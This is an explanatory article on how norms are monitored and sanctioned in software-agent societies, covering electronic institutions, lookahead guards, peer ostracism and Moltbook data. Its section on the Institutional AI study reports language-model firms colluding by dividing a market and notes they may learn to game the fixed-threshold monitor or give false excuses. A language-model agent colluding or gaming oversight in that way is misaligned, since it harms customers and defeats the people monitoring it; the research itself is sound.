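# Centralised and distributed sanctioning of norms in agent societies

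## Norms, violations and sanctions among software agents

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent society is a group of such programs that share an environment and affect one another's results. The programs may have different owners and need not act in the group's interest. Designers therefore give such societies norms, which are rules about what an agent must, may or must not do. Agents can still break these rules, so someone has to detect violations and sanction them. The designer can give that power to one authority, give it to every agent, or combine the two approaches.

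Computer scientists who study normative multi-agent systems, in which explicit norms regulate otherwise independent programs, needed a way to steer agents they had not written themselves. Economists had faced an older version of the same problem. Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1968) starts from the premise that nobody can take obedience to the law for granted, and that societies spend public and private resources to prevent offences and catch offenders. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), Fehr and Gächter reported that people punish free riders heavily even when punishing costs them money and brings them no material benefit.

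### Norms and violations

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, imagined a platform that makes a convenient running example. Agents post content on it, and its norms forbid copyrighted images and abusive or defamatory comments. If a forbidden post appears, the platform as a whole may be fined or sued. By early 2026 Moltbook, a social network where every participant is an AI agent, was a live platform of roughly this kind. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days of activity on Moltbook.

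*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) defines a norm precisely. It describes a system as a set of states with transitions between them, so that each path through the states is one possible history. A norm has four parts, written (cond; Z(φ); d; san). The condition cond switches the norm on. Z(φ) is the content, either an obligation to bring φ about, written O(φ), or a prohibition on it, written F(φ). The deadline d switches the norm off, and san is the sanction. The platform's rule about images would be roughly (agent submits a post; F(copyrighted image); always; fine of 5 tokens).

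A violation is an action or outcome that the norm forbids, or a failure to do what it requires. The deadline matters mostly for failures. An agent breaks the rule about images as soon as it posts one, but if the platform requires agents to label each post within a minute, failing to label a post becomes a violation only when the minute is up.

A sanction is a consequence attached to a violation, such as a fine, a loss of reputation or exclusion. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, also count positive reactions to compliance, and *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024) adds neutral ones. The narrower use is more common, and calling a payment for good behaviour a reward avoids some confusion.

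Whether words count as sanctions is less obvious, and the answer changes how much enforcement one finds on Moltbook. *MoltNet* (2026) examined reactions to a token-trading scheme whose machine-readable posts had spread into communities set up for other purposes. Of 886 posts that discussed the scheme, 305 were complaints. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts containing instructions drew cautionary replies more often than other posts did. They identified the cautions by keyword, though, so a reply that merely discusses a risky subject can be counted as a reprimand. By contrast, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments had received a downvote.

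These results are compatible if Moltbook's agents sometimes object to behaviour but almost never penalise it. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* calls such an objection a "tell", a message that specifies a cause and its effect. An agent that receives one can treat it as advice about a sanction that may follow. Little seems to have followed on Moltbook, where automated token-minting still made up 64.1% of the posts in the largest community over the period that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied.

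### Blocking a violation or punishing it

Regimentation makes a violation impossible by blocking the action. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe it as closing off the paths that violate the norm, and a sanction as leaving those paths open but penalising agents that take them. Raising a speeding fine from €5 to €10,000 changes how many drivers will risk a violation, but not which journeys are violations.

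Blocking violations avoids the need to detect and punish them, but there are two objections to it. The first is that blocking is not always feasible. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. A platform can enforce a three-post limit by refusing an agent's fourth post, but it cannot as easily refuse everything defamatory. The second is that norms can be mistaken. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a 10-kilometre road on which cars must stay below 15 km/h, in a system whose designer wants every car off the road within 35 minutes. If the system blocks speeding, every car misses the target, because the trip takes 40 minutes even at 15 km/h. If it fines speeding instead, the designer can lower the fine and let cars break the bad rule until someone rewrites it.

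On February 8, 2026, Moltbook's rules file limited new agents to 3 posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues class these limits as hard constraints and report that the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96. However, new agents still averaged 3.57 first-day posts afterwards, above the limit of 3. Either the limit did not block every excess post, or the researchers measured the first day differently from the platform.

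Six days later, a line in another instruction file prohibited agents from posting cryptocurrency promotion in the main community. Agents could break this rule, and many did. Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, but total posting also fell, so their share fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. After further changes on February 25, the share was 53.1%.

### The four jobs of enforcement

When agents can violate a norm, enforcing it involves detecting a possible violation, judging whether it was one, punishing it and supplying the resources for all this. Nardin and colleagues proposed a process model that already separates much of this work. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's roles. A Detector perceives behaviour that a norm regulates, an Evaluator decides whether it violates the norm and which sanction fits,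 and an Executor applies the sanction. A Controller then watches whether sanctions work and a Legislator revises the rules, though these two roles maintain the norms more than they enforce them. The model has no separate role for supplying resources, but this deserves its own row in a comparison because the arrangements differ most in who supplies them.

| Job | Single authority | Peer punishment | Mixed design |
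|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The platform's own monitor | Any agent that sees the post | An agent that volunteers to check the post |
| Judging | The platform | The agent that saw it | The volunteer, with evidence that others can check |
| Punishing | The platform | The agent that saw it | The platform's procedure, which discards the post |
| Paying | The platform | The agent that punishes | All agents that post, through a fee |

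The mixed column follows the mechanism of Alechina and colleagues. Posting costs one token. Before a post goes up, the mechanism picks a volunteer at random to check it. A volunteer that finds a violation receives 1/b tokens, where b is the share of posts that break the norm. If one post in five breaks the norm, the reward is five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, enough to pay for one post. Agents volunteer because they need tokens to post. The tokens circulate among the agents and never pass through a treasury, since a run of luck would otherwise drain or flood the system.

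A mixed design can also assign the jobs differently, with shared rules determining whether an agent is punished and another agent carrying out the punishment without any say in that decision. Yan and colleagues give a small program in which an agent called alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and there is no emergency, the rules determine that she owes a fine and oblige a second agent, bob, to apply it within two seconds. If bob does not, the rules call for his removal from the system.

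### Three meanings of "centralised"

An enforcement system may be called centralised because of who has the right to punish, where the rules come from, or where the computation runs. Only the right to punish matters for comparing sanctions. Sanctioning is centralised if only one designated authority may impose sanctions, and distributed if any agent may impose them on a violator.

On Moltbook, the operators make the rules, but any agent can punish. The operators write the instruction files, and agents fetch one of them from the platform's server every 30 minutes. Any agent may downvote any comment. The reverse is also possible, because norms can arise from agents' own interactions while the system runs, and an authority could then enforce them.

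The location of the computation can vary independently of both. In the mechanism of Alechina and colleagues, a central body keeps the list of members, makes the random choices, counts bad posts and decides when to check. They show that the agents can take over all these tasks. A leader-election algorithm, which lets a group of programs pick a member at random without trusting any one of them to choose, handles the random choices. Each agent keeps its own record of everyone's tokens, so no central computer is needed. Individual agents still can't punish a post on their own initiative, because the common procedure determines which posts are discarded. The opposite case is a game in which players punish each other but the computation runs on a single laboratory server.

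Yan and colleagues make two common complaints about central enforcement: it becomes impractical in large, highly distributed systems, and it usually relies on regimentation, which restricts the agents' autonomy. The first is mainly about where the work is done, and a designer could answer it by distributing the monitoring. The second is about blocking violations rather than punishing them. Neither shows that every agent should have the right to punish. Distributing the monitoring also has a drawback because, as *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* points out, programmers must then build monitoring and enforcement into the agents.

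### The public goods game and the price of compliance

Whether a sanction works depends first on what an agent gains by breaking the norm. The usual model is the public goods game, in which each contribution benefits the whole group but the contributor gets back less than it put in. For example, four agents each have 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among them.

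If all four agents contribute everything, the pot of 80 becomes 128 and each agent ends with 32. If one agent keeps its 20 tokens, the pot of 60 becomes 96 and each agent receives 24, so the agent that kept its tokens ends with 44. It gains 12 tokens, and each of the others loses 8. It gains 12 whatever the others do, because each token in the pot returns only 1.6/4 = 0.4 tokens to the agent that contributed it, so keeping 20 tokens saves 20 × 0.6 = 12. If all four agents keep their tokens for this reason, each ends with 20 instead of 32.

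On the content platform, an agent's contribution might be the effort of checking its posts before submitting them. Every agent benefits from a clean platform, including those that never check.

Experiments with people have used these same numbers, for instance in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* and in *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation*, where the choice was all-or-nothing. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), software agents play the same game, with a large language model choosing their actions.

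Now suppose the norm is to contribute all 20 tokens, and a violator faces a penalty of s tokens with probability p. When the others comply, the violator expects 44 − p·s and a compliant agent gets 32. A self-interested agent therefore complies if

p × s > 12,

or in general if the probability of a sanction times the penalty exceeds the gain from violating. At a probability of one half, the penalty has to exceed 24 tokens. At one in ten it has to exceed 120.

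A larger penalty can make up for poor detection only up to a point, because an agent can lose only what it has. If the harshest available fine takes all 44 tokens that the violator holds at the end of the round, no fine is enough unless the detection probability p is above 12/44, or about 27%. In an open system even this threshold may be too low because, as Alechina and colleagues point out, an agent that faces a fine can leave and return under another identity.

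The mechanism proposed by Alechina and colleagues uses no fines, and the same condition gives its checking rate. Suppose a permitted post is worth 1 to the agent and a forbidden one is worth κ, with κ greater than 1. The gain from violating is κ − 1. An agent whose forbidden post is discarded gets nothing, so the penalty is κ, and compliance requires p > (κ − 1)/κ, which is 1 − 1/κ. The platform checks posts at this threshold rate, which leaves an agent indifferent between permitted and forbidden posts. If a forbidden post is worth twice as much as a permitted one, the rate is one half. If it is worth ten times as much, the rate is nine in ten, and monitoring starts to look burdensome.

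The condition assumes that an agent knows p and s, cares only about its expected payoff and runs no risk of punishment when it complies. Real agents may not fit these assumptions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook largely ignored advice to upvote good posts when it was in a reference document, and upvoted slightly more once it became a step in the checklist they execute. Such agents do not seem to weigh a probability against a penalty.

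The condition also does not specify who pays for s. In the punishment stage of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, an agent that spends one token removes three from its target. If agents spend only whole tokens, taking more than 24 from a violator costs the punishers at least 9. A second-order free rider, which contributes its 20 tokens but leaves the punishing to others, ends up with more than the agents that punish. People in Fehr and Gächter's experiments still paid to punish, and they punished more heavily the further a free rider fell below the group's standard.

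## Enforcement by a single authority

A single authority solves part of the second-order free-rider problem. Ordinary agents no longer decide whether to punish violators, so none can gain by leaving the punishing to others. Someone still has to fund the punishment, for instance the members through a fee paid in advance (pool punishment), and whoever watches for violations needs a reason to do the work.

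The authority learns of actions because they all pass through it or because it keeps a log. It blocks or sanctions those that break an explicit norm. Enforcement can fail if there are too many actions to check, if some are invisible to the authority, if its server crashes, or if it misjudges a case or uses its power for its own benefit.

### Electronic institutions

Conventional institutions, such as auction houses, coordinate people who don't know or trust each other. Electronic institutions do the same for programs, as d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues explain in *Communicating Open Systems*. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) presented *AMELI*, general software for running such institutions. They assumed that the agents would be written by many programmers and that some might be fraudulent. Agents therefore send every message through AMELI instead of directly to each other.

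Their example is a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices. The designer divides the institution into activities called scenes. In one scene a manager matches traders who are interested in the same goods, and in another the matched traders bid. Each scene's protocol is a graph whose nodes are stages of the conversation and whose arrows specify the messages that may come next. An arrow can also carry a condition. For example, once a round's bids and offers are in, buyers may accept only the lowest offer.

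When a buyer tries to accept an offer, AMELI checks whether an arrow for that message leaves the current stage and whether the arrow's condition holds. If both are true, the conversation moves to the next stage. Otherwise, AMELI filters out the message, a form of enforcement called regimentation, and the conversation stays at the current stage.

AMELI also keeps a list of each agent's pending obligations. A norm in its language has roughly the form "if an agent has sent these messages, and has not sent those, it must send this one in that scene". Obligations are harder to enforce than protocols, because software can block a wrong message but can't make an agent send a required one.

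In this design, AMELI can monitor every message that agents send each other inside the institution, but nothing else. Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues (2011), in *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems*, describe a supply-chain marketplace in which a seller's message that it has delivered 200 kg of wire counts as the delivery. They assume that such messages are true. The marketplace includes an accountant agent that provides auditing in most activities, which helps if the other agents can trust the accountant.

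### Norms that no guard can enforce

Checking only the next message may not be enough, because a harmless step can lead to a state from which every continuation breaks a norm. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, studied how far ahead an authority has to look. Their authority, a "normative organisation", has a complete map of the system's possible states and transitions and a full record of what has happened so far, but it can look only a limited number of steps ahead.

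The organisation acts through a guard, a function that takes the history so far and returns the allowed next states. A guard enforces a norm if every history it allows complies with the norm and the system always has an allowed next state. The enforcement is perfect if the guard also allows every history that complies with the norm.

Some norms have no perfect guard. Suppose the content platform requires an agent that has posted a false claim to correct it eventually, with no deadline. At each step the agent can either wait or post the correction. It complies if it posts the correction at any step, however late, and violates the norm only if it waits forever.

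A guard that blocks waiting from the start enforces this norm, but it also forbids delays that the norm permits. Blocking waiting after a hundred steps has the same fault, because an agent that would have corrected its claim at step 101 was still complying. A perfect guard would have to allow one more wait after any number of waits, but it would then also allow the agent to wait forever, which breaks the norm. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because there is no step at which the agent has already broken the norm.

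Fines have the same problem, because the authority has no violation to penalise while a correction is still possible. The practical remedy is to set a deadline. If the agent must correct the claim within ten steps, a guard can allow nine waits and block the tenth.

Norms that forbid something from ever happening are easier to enforce. Alechina and colleagues prove that a guard can enforce them perfectly if it looks far enough ahead. In one example, the system starts at a fork, and one branch leads unavoidably to a forbidden state three steps later. A guard that looks three steps ahead blocks that branch at the fork, but one that looks only two steps ahead lets the system enter the branch and then has to block the only way forward, so the system gets stuck.

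For the simplest norms of this kind, a guard may have to look ahead as many steps as there are states in the system, which takes a lot of computation if it repeats the search at every step. Alternatively, the guard can check whether the next state is on a precomputed list of all states from which a violation is unavoidable. The time needed to build this list grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions.

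These results depend on a complete map and a perfect memory, and an open platform running other people's programs has no such map. The model also treats waiting as an action that a guard can block, but a real platform can't stop an agent from staying silent. At most, it can refuse all the agent's other posts until the correction appears.

### One set of rules on many machines

An authority that handles every message on one server can become a bottleneck, and if the server fails, the whole system stops. To address this, García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Vasconcelos, in *A Distributed Architecture for Norm Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, distributed the management of norms but kept one set of rules. They extended AMELI with a "normative structure", which consists of a record for each activity and rules that carry the consequences of one activity into another. Each record lists what agents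 have said in that activity and what they must, may or must not do.

Three kinds of internal program maintain the structure. Each outside agent has a governor that represents it, each activity has a scene manager, and normative managers hold the rules that connect activities. Suppose a client, Anne, pays for a painting job on their contract marketplace, where payment obliges the worker to do the job:

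1. Anne's agent sends the payment message to its governor, which checks whether the message is valid. If the governor can't settle this from its own record, it forwards the message to the scene manager of the payment activity, which accepts or rejects it.
2. The scene manager records an accepted payment and notifies any normative manager that has subscribed to events of this type.
3. The normative manager applies the rule and sends a new obligation to the scene manager of the work activity.
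4. That scene manager checks whether the obligation conflicts with existing norms, resolves any conflict and sends the result to the painter's governor.
5. The governor tells the painter's agent that it now has to do the job.

The programs can run on different machines, and the designer can use one normative manager for all the rules or a separate one for each rule. Neither choice gives an outside agent any power over the others, so Anne can't excuse the painter from the job or fine him for doing it badly.

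A simpler way to distribute enforcement is to give each agent a local filter that forwards only that agent's legal messages. García-Camino and colleagues object that such a filter can apply only norms about its own agent's actions. For example, Anne's payment could not create a duty for a painter who was not part of the conversation.

Conflicts between norms create further work for the authority. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of an agent that owes another agent €2 for one item and €20 for a second. A new norm then forbids it to pay that agent for anything, so it would violate a norm whether it paid or not. Their algorithm keeps the prohibition but exempts the two existing debts. It finds them in a single pass through the activity's record, so its running time grows only in proportion to the record's length. A designer could instead decide that prohibitions override debts, and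 the same mechanism would apply that choice in every case, including those where it was a mistake.

Spreading the work also makes failures less severe. Vasconcelos and colleagues contrast a central system, which works completely or not at all, with a distributed one that loses its functions gradually. This seems right, though if the scene manager for payments fails, payments presumably stop until someone restores it. They base their claim that the design scales on its structure and report no measurements under load. They also leave out penalties. If an agent misses a deadline, the record shows that it violated its obligation, but the architecture does not specify what happens to the agent next.

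### Fines for language-model firms

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a central authority that does impose penalties. Language models ran two competing firms in a repeated Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the price of a product falls as total output rises. Both firms could make the same two products, but each could make one of them more cheaply. The models were told to maximise long-run profit. They could see past prices, quantities, profits and market shares and keep notes, but could not message each other.

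The setting comes from an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which firms run by language models divided the market so that each firm dominated one product. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output, and each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50. In the competitive equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its quantities alone, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it earns the most by making 60 units. Its profit is then 1,800 per round, and customers pay 70 per unit instead of about 63.

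The study's norm required firms to choose quantities independently and avoid lasting market division. To enforce it, the researchers wrote a governance graph, a public, machine-readable list of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as Active and can move to Warning, Fined and Suspended. A warning costs nothing. Fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and suspension sets a firm's production to zero for a fixed number of rounds, such as five. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two rounds of improved behaviour earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level.

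Separate programs detect and punish. The Oracle, which uses fixed thresholds and no language model, looks for four signs:

- firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time
- firms' outputs staying unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominating a product
- a firm specialising in one product

When the signs cross the thresholds, the Oracle opens a case. Published rules then determine the response. The Controller checks that the graph permits this response, applies it and logs it.

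Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use essentially the compliance condition from the public goods game, in which the probability of a sanction times its size must at least equal the gain from violating. With the figures above, each firm gains about 356 per round by dividing the market. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which is enough if the firm is fined in at least 56% of rounds. At the 100% rate, a fine in one round out of five is enough.

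The experiment had three conditions. In the ungoverned condition, firms had only the market's incentives. In the prompt-only condition, they also read a fixed text that prohibited collusion, market division and artificial limits on output, and warned that they might be monitored. In the institutional condition, firms faced the Oracle and Controller instead, and received a notice each round with their current standing, any penalties and advice on how to recover.

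The researchers measured collusion by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms split it equally and 1 if one firm has it all. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the products, divided by the average. They calculated how far each measure exceeded its value at the competitive equilibrium, as a fraction of that value, and sorted runs into five tiers. Tier 0 means no excess on either measure. Tier 4, severe collusion, means that excess specialisation is above 1.5, excess concentration is above 0.8, or both exceed somewhat lower thresholds. In the example above, equilibrium concentration is about 0.54, so complete division gives an excess of 0.86 and falls in tier 4.

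The three models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which makes six pairings. With 15 runs per pairing, each condition had 90 runs.

| Average or share of 90 runs | Ungoverned | Prompt only | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion tier (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
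| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation (higher of the two firms) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution lowered the average tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition had mixed effects. The average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 between two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 between two copies of GPT-5 Mini. No run in any condition reached tier 0.

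The threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself, as only nine of the 90 institutional runs had no enforcement. In the other 81, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. Across all runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The institution turned down 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not shown signs of coordination for long enough.

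It is less clear that the fines caused the improvement. The notices told firms to diversify across products, which directly lowers the specialisation score, and reported their progress every round. Firms in the prompt-only condition received no such feedback. None of the three conditions included the notices without fines, so the results can't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of repeated, specific advice.

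The outcome measure is also close to what the Oracle monitors. Two firms could split both products evenly, jointly hold back output to keep prices high, and still score well on concentration and specialisation. The Oracle might catch them using its other two signs, but the collusion tier would not show the collusion. Lower profits don't show whether customers benefited either, since the fines themselves reduced profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out much of what real firms can do.

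The design partly addresses the risk that someone might capture the authority. The Controller can make only the moves listed in the public graph, and each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the rules in force, so an outsider can check whether a sanction followed them. If the log is accurate and complete, this check would expose an operator who fines a rival without grounds, but it wouldn't stop an operator from writing unfair rules. A different kind of safeguard is to let the members choose who holds power, as some groups of language-model agents do when they elect a leader.

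### Asking why an agent broke the norm

The Oracle looks only at what firms produce, not at their reasons. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that an authority's response should depend on the kind of violation. A driverless taxi that speeds on an empty road to save time breaks the same norm as one that speeds to get its passenger to a hospital, but it makes little sense to fine both.

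The architecture separates three tasks. A monitor checks which norms apply to an event and whether the agent broke any of them. If the agent broke a norm, the institution examines the agent's reasons and assigns the violation to exactly one category. An enforcement policy then determines the response.

| Kind of violation | How the institution recognises it | What the institution does |
|---|---|---|
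| Unintentional | The agent has a valid excuse | Responds more mildly and makes the norms clearer |
| Direct disobedience | No other category fits | Sanctions the agent and reviews its own monitoring |
| Justified exception | The agent has a valid justification that the policy accepts | Waives or reduces the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | The agent acts openly, explains its protest and accepts punishment | Sanctions the agent and records the protest for those who revise the norms |
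| Trolling | The agent acts openly, gives no reason and seems to want the sanction | Sanctions the agent but keeps the case out of any review of the norms |

Slavkovik and colleagues illustrate civil disobedience with a content platform that bans explicit images, including images of female nipples. Activists post such images anyway, to promote breast self-examination and the acceptance of breastfeeding, and accept that the site will ban them. Under this architecture, the authority still bans them, but it also learns that the norm may need to change, which it would miss if it only counted violations. If the activists posted the images quietly and hoped nobody would notice, the authority would treat the posts as direct disobedience.

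The norms and the enforcement policy are separate. When the institution waives the taxi's fine, the speeding stays on record as a violation and the speed limit doesn't change, so it is possible to see later how often the institution grants exceptions. If information is missing, the institution tries to complete the record before classifying the case. The record also includes any later change in classification due to new evidence.

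The weak point is that agents can give false reasons. At a minimum, a justification must be relevant, fit the agent's account of events and not contradict reliable evidence. A self-interested taxi could therefore claim a medical emergency whenever no sensor could disprove it. If the institution required proof of the emergency, it would catch more false claims but also fine some taxis that had a real emergency on board.

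Slavkovik and colleagues did not build or test the system because they judged that a toy version would teach them no more than conceptual analysis. They also assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and leave the right to contest its decisions for future work. Under this design, if the institution misclassified a taxi's genuine emergency, the taxi would have to rely on the same institution to find new evidence and correct the record.

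## Enforcement by every agent

If any agent may punish, a wrongly fined taxi doesn't depend on a single institution, because one agent's mistake doesn't bind the others. But each agent that enforces a norm then needs what a central authority would have: a way to observe other agents' conduct, a standard to judge it by, a sanction it can impose and a rule for when to impose it.

An agent on the content platform usually sees only the posts it reads and the messages it receives, and learns of anything else only if other agents tell it. Different agents must also be able to apply the standard in the same way. A list of forbidden words meets this condition, but a ban on defamation probably doesn't.

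Sanctioning can be the hardest part of enforcement for an ordinary agent. The agent can demand a fine, but the violator can refuse to pay. It can stop cooperating with the violator, but if the norm requires cooperation, the punisher then breaks the norm too. Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2009), in *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement*, point out that this can start a spiral in which nobody cooperates. In their design, an agent can always refuse to deal with a known violator without breaking the norm.

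### From a violation to a sanction

Yan and colleagues built the whole sanctioning decision into a single agent. Their programming language, NPL(s), keeps sanctions separate from norms. A norm only lists the sanction rules to check once the agent has met or missed the obligation. Each sanction rule has its own condition, such as "the agent is not in an emergency", so the same violation can lead to a sanction in one situation but not in another.

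Each agent has two stores. The De Jure store holds the norms and sanction rules, and the De Facto store holds what the agent knows about past sanctions and how well they worked. A program inside the agent, the NPL(s) engine, compares the norms with the agent's current beliefs and works out which obligations and sanctions now apply. The engine only adds a belief that a sanction is due, and the agent's own plans determine how it responds. Two agents with identical norms may therefore react differently to the same violation.

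The worked case is myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as yogurt and milk. A plant agent gives orders to unit agents, each of which runs a filling station. A valve agent at the station estimates how fast the liquid will flow, which depends on the type of liquid and on how clogged the valve is. Suppose an order calls for 200 ml, give or take 10 ml, and the bottle comes out with 180 ml. The unit agent then works through the following steps:

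1. Its engine compares the level with the permitted range and detects a violation.
2. The unit agent records the size of the error and updates its "image" of the valve agent, which is an assessment based on its own experience of that agent.
3. If the image is still above a set threshold, the unit agent imposes no sanction. One bad bottle from a reliable valve agent has no consequences.
4. If the image is below the threshold, the number of consecutive violations determines the sanction. After one or two, the valve agent has to correct its estimate of the flow. After three, it has to start the valve's self-cleaning procedure.
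5. The unit agent sends the order, and the valve agent carries it out.

The plant agent judges the unit agents in a similar way. It can lower its image of a unit, and after five consecutive violations it stops giving that unit orders and asks a human to repair the station.

These sanctions look more like maintenance than punishment, since a valve agent loses nothing by correcting its estimate. The plant agent can sanction units and units can sanction valve agents, but valve agents can't sanction anyone, so this is not yet a society in which any agent may punish any other. Yan and colleagues assume that agents carry out the sanctions they are supposed to apply. They left out the steps that check whether sanctions work and revise the norms, and they had not yet tried the system in the real plant. The case shows that an agent can make the decision by itself, but it is still unknown whether its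 sanctions lead to better-filled bottles.

### Ostracism by blocking and gossip

An agent that refuses to deal with a violator protects only itself. Ostracism is a stronger sanction because agents also stop the violator from reaching anyone else. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues make this possible with a network in which each agent has direct links only to its neighbours. To interact with anyone else, an agent asks a neighbour for a list of that neighbour's neighbours, picks one, and either interacts with it or asks it for more names. The agents between the two partners are mediators, and any mediator can block the route by giving no names.

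The partners then exchange encrypted messages along this path, which the mediators carry but can't read. If one partner breaks the norm, the other can send the mediators the readable version of the message. The mediators encrypt it again with the recipient's public key, a published code that also serves as the recipient's identity, and compare the result with the message they carried earlier. If the two match, the report is genuine. Agents elsewhere in the network don't receive the report because they never carried the message and so couldn't check it.

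Agents that enforce the norm can do so in four ways:

| Behaviour | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Avoiding | Refuses to interact with a known violator |
| Blocking | Gives a known violator no names when it asks for neighbours |
| Protecting | Leaves known violators off the list when other agents ask for neighbours |
| Informing | Reports a violation against itself to the mediators on the path |

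If every agent only avoids known violators, a violator can cheat each agent once before that agent refuses to deal with it, so one violator in a forum of 100 agents can break the norm 99 times. If every agent uses all four behaviours, the limit falls to one violation per neighbour. Each victim informs the mediators, including the neighbour that first let the violator through, and that neighbour then blocks it. A violator with ten neighbours can break the norm at most ten times, and ten such violators at most 100 times instead of 990.

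Using only some of the behaviours does not improve the worst case. If victims avoid violators but don't inform anyone, a violator can start with distant agents, and its neighbours will keep passing it on because they have no evidence against it. If victims inform the mediators but nobody blocks the violator, it can cheat the nearest agents first and then pass through them to reach the rest.

The limits also depend on the number of links. An agent with many neighbours has more routes to victims, and a network with more links allows more violations in total. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues note that in a dense network, where the average agent has links to at least half of the others, the extra behaviours add nothing to the guarantee and agents can simply avoid violators.

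### What the simulations found

These guarantees assume that all agents enforce the norm. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues tested what happens when only some do by simulating three types of agent. Enforcers obey the norm and avoid violators, and may also block, protect or inform. Violators break the norm as often as they can, and in half the settings they also avoid agents they have identified as enforcers. "Meek" agents obey the norm but never enforce it. They interact with anyone, name all their neighbours to anyone who asks, and never report a violation.

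The simulations covered four kinds of network:

- trees, in which each agent has one parent and up to nine children
- random networks
- small-world networks, in which an agent's neighbours tend to have links to each other but any two agents are only a few steps apart
- scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many links

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues simulated societies of between 10 and 200 agents for between 10 and 200 rounds. Enforcers and violators each made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the agents. The researchers ran every combination of settings 20 times, for a total of 552,960 simulations, and measured the number of forbidden actions per violator per round.

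| Change | Fall in the violation rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Enforcers from 10% to 30% of agents | 8.83 |
| Enforcers from 30% to 50% of agents | 8.96 |
| Enforcers also protect | 7.37 |
| Enforcers also block | 3.05 |
| Enforcers also inform | 0.26 |
| Random network instead of a tree | 13.37 |

The other three networks performed within 0.7 points of each other. These differences are statistically significant because there were so many runs, but they are small enough for a designer to ignore. The published results are differences between settings, not the violation rates themselves, so it's hard to tell how much violation remained under the best enforcement.

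Informing has a surprisingly tiny effect, given that the guarantee depends on it. This is because a report reveals which agent is an enforcer, so a mediator that is itself a violator can avoid that agent from then on. Informing lowered the violation rate by 1.15 points in simulations with fewer rounds than agents, because enforcers discovered violators before violators discovered them, but raised it by 0.40 points in simulations with more rounds than agents. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest that enforcers should report only to mediators they trust, or only while the society is new.

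The same effect probably explains why trees did poorly. In a tree, many paths run through a few central agents, which therefore receive many reports. Trees did best in an earlier model, described in *Friends No More* by Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, but violators in that model did not use what they learned. Once violators did, a central position helped them as much as it helped enforcers. The best network therefore depends on how clever the violators are, which a designer may not know in advance.

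*Friends No More* also reports that ostracism substantially reduces the number of victims, though its simulations counted the violations agents received, not how many different agents suffered them. In societies with many enforcers, violators ended up mostly cheating each other. The average number of violations across all agents therefore fell only modestly, and in random and small-world networks it even rose once no meek agents were left. Norm-abiding agents benefited more than this average suggests.

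### How one passive agent keeps a violator in the network

A violator is fully ostracised only when all its neighbours block it, so even one neighbour can prevent this by not blocking. Some neighbours may be meek, some may be violators themselves, and some may never have received a report. *Friends No More* concludes that complete ostracism is not always possible.

Suppose a violator V is linked to three agents, A, B and C. C is also linked to D, E, F and G. These four have links among themselves and to A and B, so the agents other than V and C form one connected group.

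If everyone uses all four behaviours, V can break the norm three times. It can cheat A directly, then B, then one agent that it reaches through C. That victim informs C, which blocks V, and V is now alone.

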